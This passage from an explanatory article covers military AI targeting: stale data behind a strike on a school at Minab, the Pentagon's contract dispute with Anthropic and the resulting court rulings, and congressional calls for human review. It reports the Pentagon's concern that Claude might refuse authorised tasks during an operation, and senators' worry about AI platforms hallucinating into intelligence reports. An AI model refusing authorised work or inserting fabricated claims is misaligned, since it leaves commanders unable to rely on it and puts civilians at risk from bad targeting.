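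If the officials are right, the over-reliance was an error of omission, in which staff took the record to be current because they saw no alert from Maven. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It is unclear why staff expected Maven to find such flaws. CNN's account may help explain it, since people used to seeing warnings about old data in one program could have assumed that another would check too. The account also makes the failure look worse, because it means that software did warn somebody.

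An ordinary check could have saved the school. Anybody who looked at a recent satellite picture of the building would have had reason to stop, without needing to understand any model. Palantir has since added a function that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work says it has already caught some. The function could be very useful as long as staff don't treat an unflagged target as verified. It also cannot find an analyst's 2019 note if the note is still in an unconnected system.

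### Anthropic's two restrictions

Hours before the bombing began, the Trump administration announced that it would ban Anthropic from government systems after a contract dispute. According to Anthropic's petition, the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop all its restrictions except the two that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

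Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the rest of the chronology, drawing on the court's opinion. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. That period ended on 2 September.

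Amodei was concerned that the government could use Claude for mass surveillance or in autonomous armed drones. The Pentagon wanted the law, not a supplier's terms, to set the limits. It also feared that Anthropic might change Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and authorised. Both concerns were reasonable. A commander can't easily plan around a tool that may refuse a task during an operation. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons after senior review, so a contract for all lawful uses could have allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in one.

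Two courts have reached different results under different laws on the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026, a federal judge in California struck down one designation and called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the company's motives did not matter under this law (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). The majority relied partly on Anthropic's statement that it builds restrictions into Claude.

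Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach any government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). No decision on the request is publicly known.

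For now the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the appeals court's ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide their models on classified networks. It is not publicly known which of them, if any, has replaced Claude in Maven.

The dispute did not concern the reported use of Claude in the Iran campaign. Neither of Anthropic's restrictions barred using Claude to help prepare targets for a person to approve, however quickly. Even if Anthropic had won every point in the negotiation, the contract would have contained no known requirement about how carefully that person must review the targets.

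### Congress turns to human review

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives that cannot pass legislation, held a hearing on military AI. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), announced a broad look at the consequences for human rights. According to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), witnesses told the commission that a person's approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, and critics warned that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate.

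That argument applies to a yellow box as much as to a chatbot's paragraph. It is a better starting point than asking whether a person is present, which is the question defence officials usually answer. Lee (2026) reports in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* that Hegseth told a Senate hearing in the spring that "targeting cycles" were among the areas where AI gives the military an advantage.

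CNN published the story of the Chinese ship two days after the commission's hearing, and members of Congress began discussing it alongside Minab. Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons wrote a letter asking for inspectors general to investigate both, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. They wrote of AI targeting platforms that produce false outputs because of "outdated input data or outright hallucination". These failures have different causes, so a better language model might have identified the ship's cargo correctly but would not have corrected a false entry in an old database. Gulf News notes that the senators' material does not independently establish either failure.

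Two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, went further in a letter to President Trump. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* quotes the letter, which was mainly about Trump's own reported conversations with the chatbot Grok. Raskin and Garcia also wrote that the public had a right to know if the military had killed schoolchildren on "the faulty advice of an AI chatbot". They raised this as a possibility, and no public evidence suggests that it happened.

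### What people asked about chatbots, and what they stopped asking

Public arguments about military AI have followed the technology in the news. In 2013, campaigners worried about weapons that would fire without approval. In 2018, Google employees objected to software that labelled drone video, and in 2024 the testimony about Lavender drew attention to scores and twenty-second reviews. In 2026 the subject was chatbots, which made some problems much easier to explain, because many people have seen a chatbot make something up but few have a feel for what a false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent means.

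Warner, Reed and Coons want professional standards strong enough to keep AI-generated errors out of all intelligence reports. Nobody can guarantee that, since reports written by people contain errors too. A more realistic rule would require every intelligence report to identify the passages a model wrote and link each claim to its source. The officials who stopped the boarding could then have found the problem before any aircraft took off.

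The quarrel with Anthropic also exposed the military's dependence on one supplier. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, admitted that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and said it would not happen again. Having several suppliers solves that problem but creates a smaller one. Reviewers who know that one model tends to leave out dates, for example, will have to learn its replacement's weaknesses.

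The older models underneath the chatbots received much less attention. A person who asks only whether Claude helped select a target will not find out what threshold the detector used or whether anybody opened the image. The argument over autonomous weapons also drew attention away from the approvals people were already giving and towards a future in which nobody approves a strike.

Two recent efforts come closer to the reviewer's problem. The House committee's defence bill would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, November 2026) sets out what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting and about its protections for civilians, treating the software and the people around it together.

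That combination matters most for Minab. The Pentagon could truthfully say that no chatbot recommended the school without explaining why the missiles hit it. More useful questions would be who last looked at a current picture of the building, and whether the officer who approved the target could see how old the record was.
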